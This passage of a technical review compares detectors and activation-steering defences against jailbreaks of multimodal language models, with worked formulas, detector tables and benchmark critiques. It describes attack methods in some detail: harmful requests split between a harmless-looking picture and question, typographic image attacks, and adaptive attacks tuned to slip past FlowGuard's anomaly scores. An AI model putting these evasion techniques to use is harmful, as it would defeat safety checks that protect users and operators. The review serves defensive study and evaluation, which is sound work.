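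All four of Jiang and colleagues' test sets contain benign inputs. On LLaVA, AUROC was 0.87 and 0.98 for the two text sets, nearly 1.00 for one image set and 0.85 for the other. The average across the four sets was 0.92 for LLaVA, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL. Because they computed AUROC separately for each set, these figures don't show whether one threshold would work for both text and images.

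HiddenDetect did worse in independent tests on FigStep, the source of the pictures of written requests. A later team measured an AUROC of 0.58 on these attacks, although it and the earlier team both took their benign examples from versions of MM-Vet. In tests by Azov and colleagues, HiddenDetect missed all the FigStep visual jailbreaks at thresholds set to keep false alarms rare (0.305 for text and 0.401 for images). A detector can have a moderate AUROC and still fail this way, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including very permissive ones, while an operator needs good detection at strict thresholds.

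HiddenDetect also depends on the model's tendency to refuse, which attackers try to suppress. Jiang and colleagues found that for jailbreaks this signal is weaker and peaks in later layers, and that it peaks latest when the jailbreak includes a generated picture. Attacks succeed more often when the peak comes later. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that openly harmful text reliably activates computation related to refusal, while risky combinations of image and text often do not. The detector may therefore be least useful on the inputs the model handles worst.

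*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) classifies text by how a harm signal develops through the layers, including where it first appears and how steadily it rises. With OLMo2-7B, the method reached an average F1 of 0.89 on eight text benchmarks. If images delay the signal, a classifier that learned the signal's usual timing from text might misclassify them.

### Representational Contrastive Scoring

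Some detectors may recognise unfamiliar inputs rather than harmful ones. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) make this their main criticism of JailDAM, a 2025 detector that learns only from benign inputs and flags whatever departs from them. In a version of JailDAM's original test, 95% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. When Hua and colleagues added benign inputs from new fields, such as questions about medical images, that share fell to 57%. AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of attacks in the test, fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

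The original test was also easy to pass. Hua and colleagues scored each input by how far its hidden state in LLaVA lay from those of 414 benign training examples. This score used no information about attacks, yet it gave an AUROC of 0.99. The benign test inputs came from the same collection as the training examples and the attacks came from other collections, so a detector only needed to tell the collections apart. The same problem could inflate HiddenDetect's image results, since all its benign images came from MM-Vet.

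Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS) compares each input with both benign and malicious examples. Hua and colleagues choose layers using pairs of prompts that are nearly identical in meaning, except that one is harmful. They look for layers where the two classes are far apart relative to their spread, which turn out to be layers 14–16 in LLaVA-1.6 and 20–22 in Qwen2.5-VL. A small trained network then compresses the hidden state at the last position, typically from about 4,096 numbers to 256. Its training minimises

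L = αL_dataset + β max(0, m − ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖)

The first term groups inputs from the same dataset and separates those from different datasets. The second pushes the average benign and malicious vectors at least m apart. Performance fell markedly without either term. However, the first term teaches the network to recognise which dataset an input came from, which may not help with traffic that resembles none of the datasets.

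One version of the detector describes each dataset d by its average μ_d and covariance Σ_d, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance from an input z to the dataset is

D(z, d) = √((z − μ_d)ᵀ Σ_d⁻¹ (z − μ_d))

The score is the distance to the nearest benign dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the benign data have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the malicious data have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. An input at 3 is halfway between the averages, but it is 3 standard deviations from the benign data and 1.5 from the malicious data. Its score is therefore 1.5, which suggests that it is malicious. The other version uses the distance to the 50th-nearest benign example minus the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious one.

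The subtraction prevents some unfamiliar inputs from being flagged. If a medical scan is 9 from the benign data and 12 from the malicious data, a detector that accepts only inputs within 4 of the benign data would flag it. Its RCS score is 9 − 12 = −3, so an RCS detector with a threshold of zero would let it through.

Hua and colleagues tested RCS on equal numbers of benign and malicious inputs, with and without images. The attacks included a type absent from the training data. The table shows results from the most accurate layer for each version of RCS.

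| Detector | LLaVA-1.6: attacks caught | LLaVA-1.6: FPR | Qwen2.5-VL: attacks caught | Qwen2.5-VL: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, nearest neighbours | 94.1% | 10.1% | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | 97.2% | 15.2% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| HiddenDetect | 79.9% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| JailGuard | 86.0% | 35.3% | 64.1% | 51.9% |

RCS did best on both models, but it flagged at least 10% of benign inputs. Hua and colleagues argue that because the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher, an operator could choose a threshold that keeps the FPR below 1% and still catches most attacks.

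Azov and colleagues tried something similar with the nearest-neighbour version on other models, setting thresholds by the one-in-a-thousand rule they used for SALLIE. On new test data, the false positive rate on Phi-3.5 was 32% for text and 9% for images, and on Gemma-3 it was 4% for text and 34% for images. Hua and colleagues' threshold rule did worse on images, flagging more than 90% of the benign ones on both models. Results also varied with the random seed used in training. Three runs on Gemma-3 gave F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32 for text. Azov and colleagues were reimplementing a rival method, but Hua and colleagues also report high variation between runs, which they attribute to having only 2,000 training examples.

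Hua and colleagues conclude that a detector needs the protected model's own hidden states, because classifiers using vectors from FLAVA, a separate multimodal model, were only about 60% accurate. But when they adapted JailDAM to learn from both benign and malicious CLIP vectors, it reached 84.5% accuracy, slightly better than HiddenDetect did with LLaVA's hidden states. This result weakens their conclusion, since learning from both classes may matter as much as where the vectors come from.

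RCS and OmniGuard both adapt quickly to new kinds of attack, but they need examples. RCS failed to detect attacks spread over several turns of conversation until Hua and colleagues added 5–10 examples to its training data. OmniGuard's accuracy on requests disguised as computer code rose from about 50% without examples to nearly 100% with fewer than five. An operator would have to discover a new attack before training either detector to catch it.

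### SALLIE and threshold calibration

SALLIE's pool of stored examples contains about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious texts and images, with jailbreaks and prompt injections in one malicious class. For an input x, the score is

p(x) = (1/|L|) Σ (number of malicious examples among the k nearest in layer l) / k

The sum runs over a set L of neighbouring layers, and "nearest" means the highest cosine similarity at the last position. Suppose k is 3 and the detector uses two layers. If two of the three nearest examples are malicious in one layer and all three are malicious in the other, the score is (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83. The detector would flag this input at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.90.

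Even when text and image examples are pooled, examples in one modality may not help detect attacks in the other. Plots by Azov and colleagues show the two modalities in different regions of the hidden-state space, so an image's nearest examples are probably other images. If so, SALLIE would act much like two separate detectors, one for text and one for images. Using a pool of text alone to detect image attacks would test this.

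Azov and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the settings:

- *Shared* settings use the same k, compression, relative layer range and threshold for every model, with one group of settings for text and another for images.
- *Threshold-only* calibration keeps the shared settings but chooses a new threshold for each model and modality.
- *Full calibration* chooses everything separately for each model and modality.

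The shared settings were chosen using Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. Gemma-4-E2B was not used to choose them, so its results show whether the settings transfer to a new model. The stored examples for Gemma-4-E2B still had to come from its own hidden states. The table gives F1 on the test data.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold-only | Full calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
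| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The large gains on images come from giving each model its own threshold. The shared threshold was 0.90 because it had to keep false alarms low on both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. Gemma-3 needed a threshold that high, but Phi-3.5 needed only 0.68 and Gemma-4 only 0.61. With Gemma-4's own threshold, the detector caught 623 of 646 image attacks on that model and flagged 3 of 460 benign images. It caught a smaller share of text attacks, 609 of 913.

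The detector still performed poorly on SmolVLM2 with new thresholds. Azov and colleagues had left this model out of the search for shared settings because no candidate met the false-alarm limit with it included. With the shared layers and k, no threshold met the limit for text, so the 0.32 in the table comes from the threshold with the fewest false alarms. Even with full calibration, the detector did far worse on SmolVLM2 than on the other models. SmolVLM2's hidden states may separate benign and malicious inputs less clearly, but the model also differs in size, architecture and training, and the experiment does not isolate the cause.

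With threshold-only calibration, the text and image thresholds were nearly equal on Phi-3.5 (0.69 and 0.68) and Gemma-4 (0.59 and 0.61), but not on Gemma-3 (0.61 and 0.90). The much larger gap on Phi-3.5 mentioned earlier appears only with full calibration. A single threshold might therefore work for both modalities on some models, but SALLIE would still not be a fully shared detector, because text and images use different layers and values of k.

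Text and images may also need different ways of reading the hidden states. On Gemma-3, averaging the states over all positions caught 76% of the 140 image injections that SALLIE otherwise missed, but it also flagged more than 80% of benign texts. OmniGuard averages over positions for every modality without such a high error rate on mixed text sets, perhaps because it trains a classifier instead of comparing neighbours.

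The calibration data help explain why false alarms exceeded the limit of one in a thousand. Of the 14,292 benign texts, 14,042 were exam questions from a single benchmark. The 1,000 benign images all came from one collection, and the limit allowed at most one false alarm among them. On the test data, fully calibrated SALLIE on Phi-3.5 flagged 5% of benign images from MM-Vet but 37% of those from LLaVA-Bench. An operator could see either rate, depending on the kinds of pictures users send.

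### False alarms when attacks are rare

The tests above contain about as many attacks as benign inputs, or more. Suppose instead that one input in 1,000 is malicious and a detector catches 90% of attacks with an FPR of 1%. Among a million inputs, it catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign inputs. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are malicious, t the share of attacks caught and f the FPR, then

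share of alarms that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

At an FPR of 0.1%, false alarms fall to 999 and about 47% of alarms are correct. The table applies the formula to published results, again assuming one malicious input in 1,000.

| Detector | Attacks caught | FPR | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, nearest neighbours, on LLaVA-1.6 | 94.1% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5, text, full calibration | 65.7% | 0.5% | 12% |
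| SALLIE on Gemma-4-E2B, images, threshold-only | 96.4% | 0.7% | 13% |

A detector that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise many in use. Running on Phi-3.5 with threshold-only calibration, SALLIE caught 97.5% of image attacks and flagged none of the 460 benign images. According to Azov and colleagues, that result is consistent with a true FPR of up to 0.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, only about 11% of alarms would be correct. Showing with similar confidence that the FPR is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign inputs without a false alarm, and those inputs would have to resemble the operator's real traffic.

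Harmless requests that sound dangerous are particularly likely to cause false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested text probes on such requests. On the set used to develop them, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so the hidden states evidently contain useful information beyond the choice of words. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests in another set, written to sound harmful. After transfer to distilled versions of the same models, they flagged 38–68%. The usual benign examples in multimodal tests are ordinary questions about pictures, which are much easier to recognise as harmless.

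The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with flagged inputs. Blocking 9,990 benign requests in a million to stop 900 attacks might be unacceptable. But sending all 10,890 flagged inputs to a slower second check would affect only about 1% of traffic, so a detector could still serve as a first stage even if most of its alarms are false.

### Transfer between modalities

In terms of the four senses of "modality-agnostic", the detectors share different amounts.

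| Detector | Same procedure | Same weights | Same threshold | Unseen modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | Yes | No | No | Not shown |
| SALLIE | Yes | Nearly | No | Not shown |
| HiddenDetect | Yes | Yes | Possible, but not shown | Not shown |
| RCS | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its developers' tests | Not shown |

RCS comes closest to a single detector because Hua and colleagues used the same layer, projection and threshold for inputs with and without images. Their main results combine both kinds of input, so the threshold may work better for one than the other. When Azov and colleagues chose a separate layer and threshold for each modality, RCS still produced many false alarms.

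All four detectors were built using examples from every modality they were tested on, so their results don't show whether a detector built only from text would work on images or speech. SALLIE's success on Gemma-4 shows that settings can transfer to a new model, but it doesn't show that a detector can transfer to a new modality.

Related defences provide some indirect evidence. *OmniGuard* (2025), a separate project with the same name, trained a guard model that writes out its reasoning and left some modalities out of training. Its F1 on audio was 65.1% without audio training data and 64.6% with it, so the transfer was good but the performance was modest. *SafeNexus* (2026) strengthens a model's safety-related neurons and made attacks through video less successful without using video data. Video is an easier test of transfer than speech because it consists largely of images.

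A direct test would fix a detector's layer, weights and threshold using text alone, then run it on harmful and benign images or recordings. Reporting AUROC, FPR and the share of attacks caught would help explain any failure. If AUROC stayed high while the FPR rose, the signal would have transferred and only the threshold would need adjusting, perhaps using only benign recordings. A low AUROC would mean the signal had not transferred. The steering experiments by D'Incà and colleagues give reason to expect a low AUROC when a simple text direction is applied to images without centring.

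## What if the harm lies only in the combination of inputs?

An image filter tends to pass a photograph of a bomb, and a text filter tends to pass "How do I make this?", because blocking every such input would stop many ordinary requests. Together, the two inputs form a request for bomb-making instructions. AdvBench-Omni's split requests exploit the same weakness. Improving either filter does not help much, because each receives only half of the request.

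### Four pairs of pictures and questions

Suppose users send one of two pictures with one of two questions. All four pairs are equally likely, and only one is harmful.

| | "What is this?" | "How do I make this?" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of bread | Harmless | Harmless |
| Picture of a bomb | Harmless | Harmful |

A filter that checks only the question can flag every "How do I make this?", which catches all the harmful pairs but also flags a third of the harmless ones. If it allows that question, it catches none of the harmful pairs. The same is true of a filter that checks only the picture.

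Information theory can measure what each filter lacks. If an outcome has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One pair in four is harmful, so the initial uncertainty about harm is H(1/4), or 0.811 bits. A picture of bread reduces this to zero, while a picture of a bomb raises it to 1 bit because harm is then as likely as not. On average, 0.5 bits remain, so the picture gives 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about harm. The question also gives 0.311 bits. The pair gives all 0.811 bits, 0.189 more than the sum of the two separate amounts.

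In this example, an operator could combine the filters and block a pair only when both filters flag their inputs. That fails when neither input is more suspicious than its alternatives. Suppose the picture shows bleach or ammonia, and the user asks about mixing the pictured product with bleach or ammonia. Mixing the two releases toxic gas, but mixing either with itself does not. Each input alone gives 0 bits of information about harm, and the pair gives 1 bit. Each filter would assign the same risk to every input, so no rule for combining their scores could separate harmful pairs from harmless ones.

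Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, divides information into parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either input, unique information (U) from only one of them, and synergistic information (S) only from both together. For the bread and bomb example,

R + U_picture = 0.311

R + U_question = 0.311

R + U_picture + U_question + S = 0.811

The three equations contain four unknowns, so solving them requires a further definition, such as one of redundancy, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives S − R = 0.189, so synergy equals 0.189 bits only if there is no redundancy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats this figure as a lower bound on synergy. Under Williams and Beer's definition, redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits, as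 *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports for a logically identical example.

The picture and the question carry redundant information about harm even though they are independent, because either can rule out harm on its own, as a picture of bread or the question "What is this?" does. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) calls this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the rule that links the inputs to the outcome and not from any similarity between the inputs.

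### FlowGuard

FlowGuard, the detector described in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, adapts these ideas to a model's predictions. It runs the protected model three times: on the question alone, on the picture with the neutral prompt "Describe this image", and on the picture and question together. Each run gives a probability for every token that could begin the answer. Call the three distributions P_t (text), P_v (vision) and P_m (both). FlowGuard computes four numbers from them:

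U_v = D(P_m ‖ P_t)

U_t = D(P_m ‖ P_v)

R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v)

S = ½[H(P_t) + H(P_v)] − H(P_m)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which JailGuard also uses. JSD is a symmetric version that ranges from 0 to 1. U_v is large when adding the picture greatly changes the prediction made from text alone. R measures how well the separate predictions agree, and S measures how much more certain the model becomes when it has both inputs.

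For example, suppose an answer can begin with only two tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 50% and 50% from the text alone, and 90% and 10% from the picture alone. If the combined prediction is 95% and 5%, S is 0.73 − 0.29, or about 0.45. If the combined prediction is 50% and 50%, S is 0.73 − 1, or about −0.27. In one of the paper's experiments, S averaged 0.42 on benign inputs and −0.31 under attack.

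An isolation forest then tests whether the four numbers are unusual. This standard method splits the data at random until each point is alone, which takes fewer splits for unusual points. FlowGuard's forest was trained only on benign data, using 10,000 picture-question pairs from VQAv2, a collection of everyday questions about photographs. Using 2,000 pairs worked about as well. A classifier trained instead on attacks from MM-SafetyBench reached an AUROC of 0.98 on that benchmark but only 0.56 on VLSU, a benchmark of harmful combinations, where the isolation forest scored 0.89.

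The four numbers are not a true information decomposition, which the paper considers too computationally demanding for this purpose. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) does estimate such a decomposition, layer by layer within a model, and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* does so across 26 models. In the bread and bomb example, synergy was information about harm, whereas FlowGuard's S is certainty about the first token of the answer. A model that confidently started to answer a harmful request could therefore have a high S, which FlowGuard treats as normal.

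The main tests used nine attacks, with three each through text, images and both. The table shows average attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench for LLaVA-1.5. Llama Guard 4 is a separate safety classifier, and the "hidden-state outliers" method applies FlowGuard's type of outlier detection to the model's final-layer hidden states.

| Attack type | No defence | CIDER | Llama Guard 4 | Hidden-state outliers | FlowGuard |
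|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 54.6% | 49.0% | 6.9% | 38.9% | 11.7% |
| Image | 63.7% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Both | 92.6% | 23.0% | 13.5% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

FlowGuard was best against attacks that used both modalities. Its advantage over the hidden-state detector suggests that comparing predictions helps, though a detector trained on labelled examples could use hidden states better than this one did. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, and the average attack success rate across attack types was 7.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model. FlowGuard doesn't need hidden states, so it can also protect some commercial models. On GPT-4.1-mini, where probabilities are available for only the 20 most likely tokens, the average was 10.4%.

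FlowGuard took about 1.3 seconds per input before the model began its answer, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4 and 8.5 for CIDER. The paper gives its false positive rate as 2.4%. At that rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 24 false alarms per attack. The true rate may be higher, because accuracy on three benign test sets also fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The two figures match only if LLaVA would have answered every flagged question correctly, but its accuracy without a defence was 56–82%. If FlowGuard flagged questions regardless of whether LLaVA would answer them correctly, the false positive rate would be about 3.4%.

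The paper also tests attacks designed to evade FlowGuard by pulling the four numbers towards their benign average. With a weak pull, 88% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model but had high anomaly scores. A strong pull hid the attacks, but only 7% succeeded. The paper concludes that attackers can't have both stealth and success, but it tested only four strengths. At an intermediate strength, 42% of attacks succeeded and AUROC fell to 0.78, so attacks overlapped considerably with benign inputs. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one attempt that succeeds and goes undetected.

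### Harmless inputs that conflict

FlowGuard assumes that benign pictures and questions lead to compatible predictions and that attacks disrupt this compatibility. The paper illustrates an attack with a photo of household chemicals and the question "What can I cook with this?" The question suggests food, which conflicts with the picture. But the same question with a photo of a stapler would also create a conflict, and it would be a harmless joke.

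Irony, trick questions and false captions all create conflicts between text and image. Someone might post a photo of a flooded kitchen with "Great start to the holiday. What should I do first?" Someone else might ask the colour of the cat in a photo of a dog, which could leave the model about as likely to name a colour as to correct the question. A fact-checker might submit a news photo with a false caption and ask whether they match. A detector that flagged these inputs would block some of the tasks for which people most need a model that compares text and pictures.

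FlowGuard may miss many such conflicts in topic because it uses only the first token, and answers about holidays and floods can both begin with "First". Missing these conflicts would prevent some false alarms, but it would also make a conflict in topic a weak sign of an attack.

The paper's results cast doubt on agreement as a signal. On VLSU, agreement (R) alone had an AUROC of about 0.32. If low agreement counts as suspicious, as the paper's reasoning implies, an AUROC below 0.5 means that text and picture predictions tended to agree more for harmful pairs than for benign ones. Uncertainty (S) alone scored above 0.88 on the attack benchmarks, so FlowGuard seems to rely more on the model's uncertainty than on disagreement between the inputs.

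The detector's AUROC was highest, about 0.97, on harmful requests without any added attack. LLaVA did not comply with most of these requests even without a defence, so the detector may partly be detecting the start of a refusal, which would be rare among answers to VQAv2 questions. Comparing requests that LLaVA refused with those it answered would test this.

The benign tests include VizWiz, which contains questions from blind users, often with blurred or badly framed photos, and MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that sound sensitive. FlowGuard lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points on VizWiz and 2.6 on MOSSBench, so it does not flag everything unlike VQAv2. Neither result shows how it handles deliberate contradictions between a picture and its text.

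Other research suggests that benign inputs vary. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* that the balance of redundant, unique and synergistic information changes from one input to the next. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2026) found low synergy in six vision-language models across six benchmarks. These measures differ from FlowGuard's, so they don't refute its premise, but they are a reason to calibrate FlowGuard on more than one collection of benign questions. A more direct test would pair each harmful conflict with a harmless one, such as the chemicals with the stapler.

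### CIDER and DefenSee

CIDER also compares a picture with its text, but it looks for adversarial perturbations, not harmful combinations. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that perturbed images were closer to harmful questions in embedding space than clean images were. The difference varied too much between questions to support a fixed cut-off, so they measured how similarity changed after denoising. If E_text, E_original and E_denoised are the vectors for the question, the original image and the cleaned image, CIDER flags the input when

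cos(E_text, E_original) − cos(E_text, E_denoised) > τ

CIDER denoises the image for up to 350 steps and checks its similarity to the text every 50 steps. For example, a fall in similarity from 0.30 to 0.22 is a change of 0.08, which would exceed a threshold of 0.05. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of clean images passed. CIDER then detected about 80% of 800 attacks, which combined 160 harmful questions with what appear to be only five perturbed images.

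The questions in this test were openly harmful, so a text filter could have caught many of them. In the bread and bomb example, CIDER would probably pass the harmful pair, because a clean photo of a bomb still shows a bomb after denoising. CIDER can also mistake a poor photo for an attack. In the FlowGuard team's tests, it reduced LLaVA's accuracy on VizWiz from 56% to 35%.

DefenSee is better suited to harmful combinations. Wang and colleagues at ST Engineering designed it to analyse the image separately before a language model processes the whole request. One tool highlights the regions that most affect an image model, another cuts out the foreground, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o describes the first two tools' outputs. DefenSee then gives the protected model a single prompt containing these descriptions, the extracted text and the user's question, with instructions to refuse if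 the request could lead to a harmful answer and otherwise to respond safely.

DefenSee calls this a consistency check, but it prompts the model to judge harm, not agreement. An ironic caption should therefore pass if the model understands it. For the bomb photo, the prompt would contain both the word "bomb" and "How do I make this?", so the model's text-based safety training could apply. However, the check can't account for anything the descriptions leave out.

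On MM-SafetyBench, DefenSee cut the attack success rate for MiniGPT4 from 46–49%, depending on the type of image, to 0.9–1.7%. ECSO, which also replaces images with descriptions but uses the protected model to write them, left the rate above 41%. Part of DefenSee's advantage may come from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than MiniGPT4. On one image type, removing any one of the three image tools raised the success rate only from 1.8% to 1.9–2.3%, so no single tool was essential.

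DefenSee also made the models refuse 12–14% of benign requests from MM-Vet. It took about 6.7 seconds per request, including the answer, compared with 5.2 seconds without a defence. To limit unnecessary refusals, it uses CLIP to compare each request with small sets of malicious and benign examples, and skips the full check for requests that seem safe. So a harmful combination that resembles a benign example could avoid the full check.

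### Benchmarks that reveal the harm in the text

MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions on 13 topics, such as fraud and malware. Each comes with three images: a generated picture, a harmful phrase in black letters on white, and the two joined together. The questions are meant to look harmless without the image. However, a filter that reads writing in images could find the harmful phrase in two of the three images without reading the question. Low attack success on this benchmark therefore does not prove that a defence can recognise harm that exists only in a combination.

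The question itself reveals the harm in other benchmarks. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this visual safety information leakage. They used Llama Guard 3 Vision to judge picture-question pairs, then the questions alone.

| Benchmark | Pair judged unsafe | Pair and question alone both judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8% | 54.4% |
| JailbreakV, original questions | 65.4% | 65.0% |
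| HarmBench, multimodal part | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4% | 91.1% |

The differences are all below one percentage point, so the judge almost never needed the picture to recognise harm, but a judge that ignored pictures would give the same result. The judge in this test classified only 31% of the HarmBench pairs as unsafe, and the picture may matter in some of the pairs it missed. Hu and colleagues also ran the test with GPT-4o as the judge.

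Their training experiment is stronger evidence. Safety training on text alone raised LLaVA-1.5's rate of safe answers on VLSafe from 25.3% to 99.6%, close to the 99.9% from the best training on pictures and text. A model can evidently do well on VLSafe from the questions alone, so FlowGuard's low attack success rates there are weak evidence that it protects against harmful combinations. On VLSU, which is more relevant, harmful requests without an added attack succeeded 3.1% of the time with FlowGuard and 36.8% without it.

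To build VLSBench, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL generate harmful questions about pictures, then had GPT-4o reword the questions to remove the harmful content. They filtered the results and reviewed them by hand, which left 2,241 question-picture pairs. One question asks about getting "fast results with this equipment", and the picture shows drugs and syringes.

Models from 2023 and 2024 did badly on this benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered safely, by refusing or giving a suitable warning, in 6.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 21.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 49.8%. Text-only safety training raised LLaVA's score to 14.0%, while the best training with pictures raised it to 35.5%. *MSTS* (2025), a separate set of 400 unsafe picture-text prompts, also includes text-only versions. The two models tested on both versions misunderstood the multimodal prompts more often and gave more unsafe answers to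 them.

VLSBench has weaknesses too. Some of its pictures are unsafe in themselves, so a picture filter might catch them. Two detectors of sexual and other unsuitable images flagged none, but such detectors may not recognise weapons or drugs. In a sample of 200 questions, Qwen2-VL gave safe answers to 16.0% with the pictures and 29.5% without them. The increase may be because some questions still hint at harm, or because the model refused when it had no picture to discuss. The benchmark also contains only harmful pairs, so it can't measure over-refusal.

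The DefenSee and FlowGuard papers don't report results on VLSBench. A better benchmark would also combine each harmful pair's picture with a harmless question, and its question with a harmless picture, as in the bread and bomb example. Researchers would still need to compare each defence with filters that receive only one input, because a filter that read only the question would have an AUROC of 0.83 on the four pairs in that example, even though it could not distinguish bread from a bomb.

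## Can refusal be restored by correcting activations?

If a model answers harmful requests because its hidden states lie in the wrong place, a developer can try to move those states while the model runs. The simplest method takes a hidden state h in a chosen layer and adds a refusal direction d, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h + αd

The strength α sets how far the state moves. The model's weights stay the same, and adding one vector takes almost no time.

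### The trouble with a fixed strength

A fixed α moves every input the same distance along d, so raising α is like lowering a detector's threshold and can't change which inputs lie closest to refusal. Suppose a model refuses any request whose position along d exceeds 5. Two harmful requests are at 2 and 4, and two benign ones are at 0 and 3. With α = 1.5, the model refuses only the harmful request at 4. With α = 3.5, it refuses both harmful requests but also the benign one at 3.

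Wang and colleagues, who built AdvBench-Omni, measured this trade-off on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They added the text refusal vector in layers 15 to 17 while the model processed requests split between text and another modality.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 38.8% |

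A weak push therefore helped at little cost, but the last few points of safety were very expensive.

Strong steering can also make a model much worse at ordinary tasks. When Guo and colleagues added a fixed refusal vector to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench fell from 65.7% to 3.3%, but accuracy on OmniBench, whose questions require both a picture and a recording, fell from 32.4% to 15.0%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the steered model must often have given no usable answer.

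Newer methods try to avoid these drawbacks by adjusting the strength of the correction for each input, or by moving hidden states only in directions that benign inputs don't use.

### MARS: steering images with a direction from text

MARS, the method by D'Incà and colleagues, takes its refusal direction from text alone. It first removes the component common to all images, which would otherwise push safe images towards refusal. If μ is the average hidden state for a set of randomly coloured images, an input's centred projection is

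p = (h − μ)·d

Suppose a safe image has a projection of 3.2 on the refusal direction, an unsafe image has 4.0, and the neutral images average 3.5. Centring subtracts this average, which leaves −0.3 for the safe image and +0.5 for the unsafe one. MARS then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so it steers only the unsafe image.

To set the strength, MARS measures the distance from the centred state to the average state for accepted text and to the average for refused text, and takes the shorter distance, r. The strength is r/p, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the vector MARS adds is (r/p) × p × d, or rd. If an unsafe image's centred state is 6 units from the accepted average and 4 from the refused one, MARS moves it 4 units along d. This is meant to keep the new state within the region that the text examples cover.

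Because p cancels, the projection determines whether MARS steers an image but not how far. MARS moves an image with a projection of +0.01 as far as one with a projection of +0.5 if both have the same r. A small error in the neutral average can therefore change whether MARS steers an image whose projection is near zero. If that average had been 3.1 in the example, MARS would have steered the safe image as well.

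MARS steers at one layer, which it also chooses mainly from text. It scores each layer in three ways:

- the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a second one computed from different texts
- the share of new texts whose hidden states lie nearer to the correct average
- how far safe texts lie on the safe side of the midpoint between the two averages

It rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across the layers, adds the scores, and picks the layer with the highest total. The chosen layers were between 22 and 26 in the five models tested. Gemma 3 refused 43.3% of unsafe images when D'Incà and colleagues steered it at the chosen layer, but only 0.8% when they steered it at every layer.

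The table shows results without and with MARS. The image columns come from captioning tasks, and the video column comes from harmful videos paired with innocent-sounding prompts. MMMU is a set of university-level test questions that include images.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Video attacks refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | – | 39.8% → 39.8% |
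| Molmo2 | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

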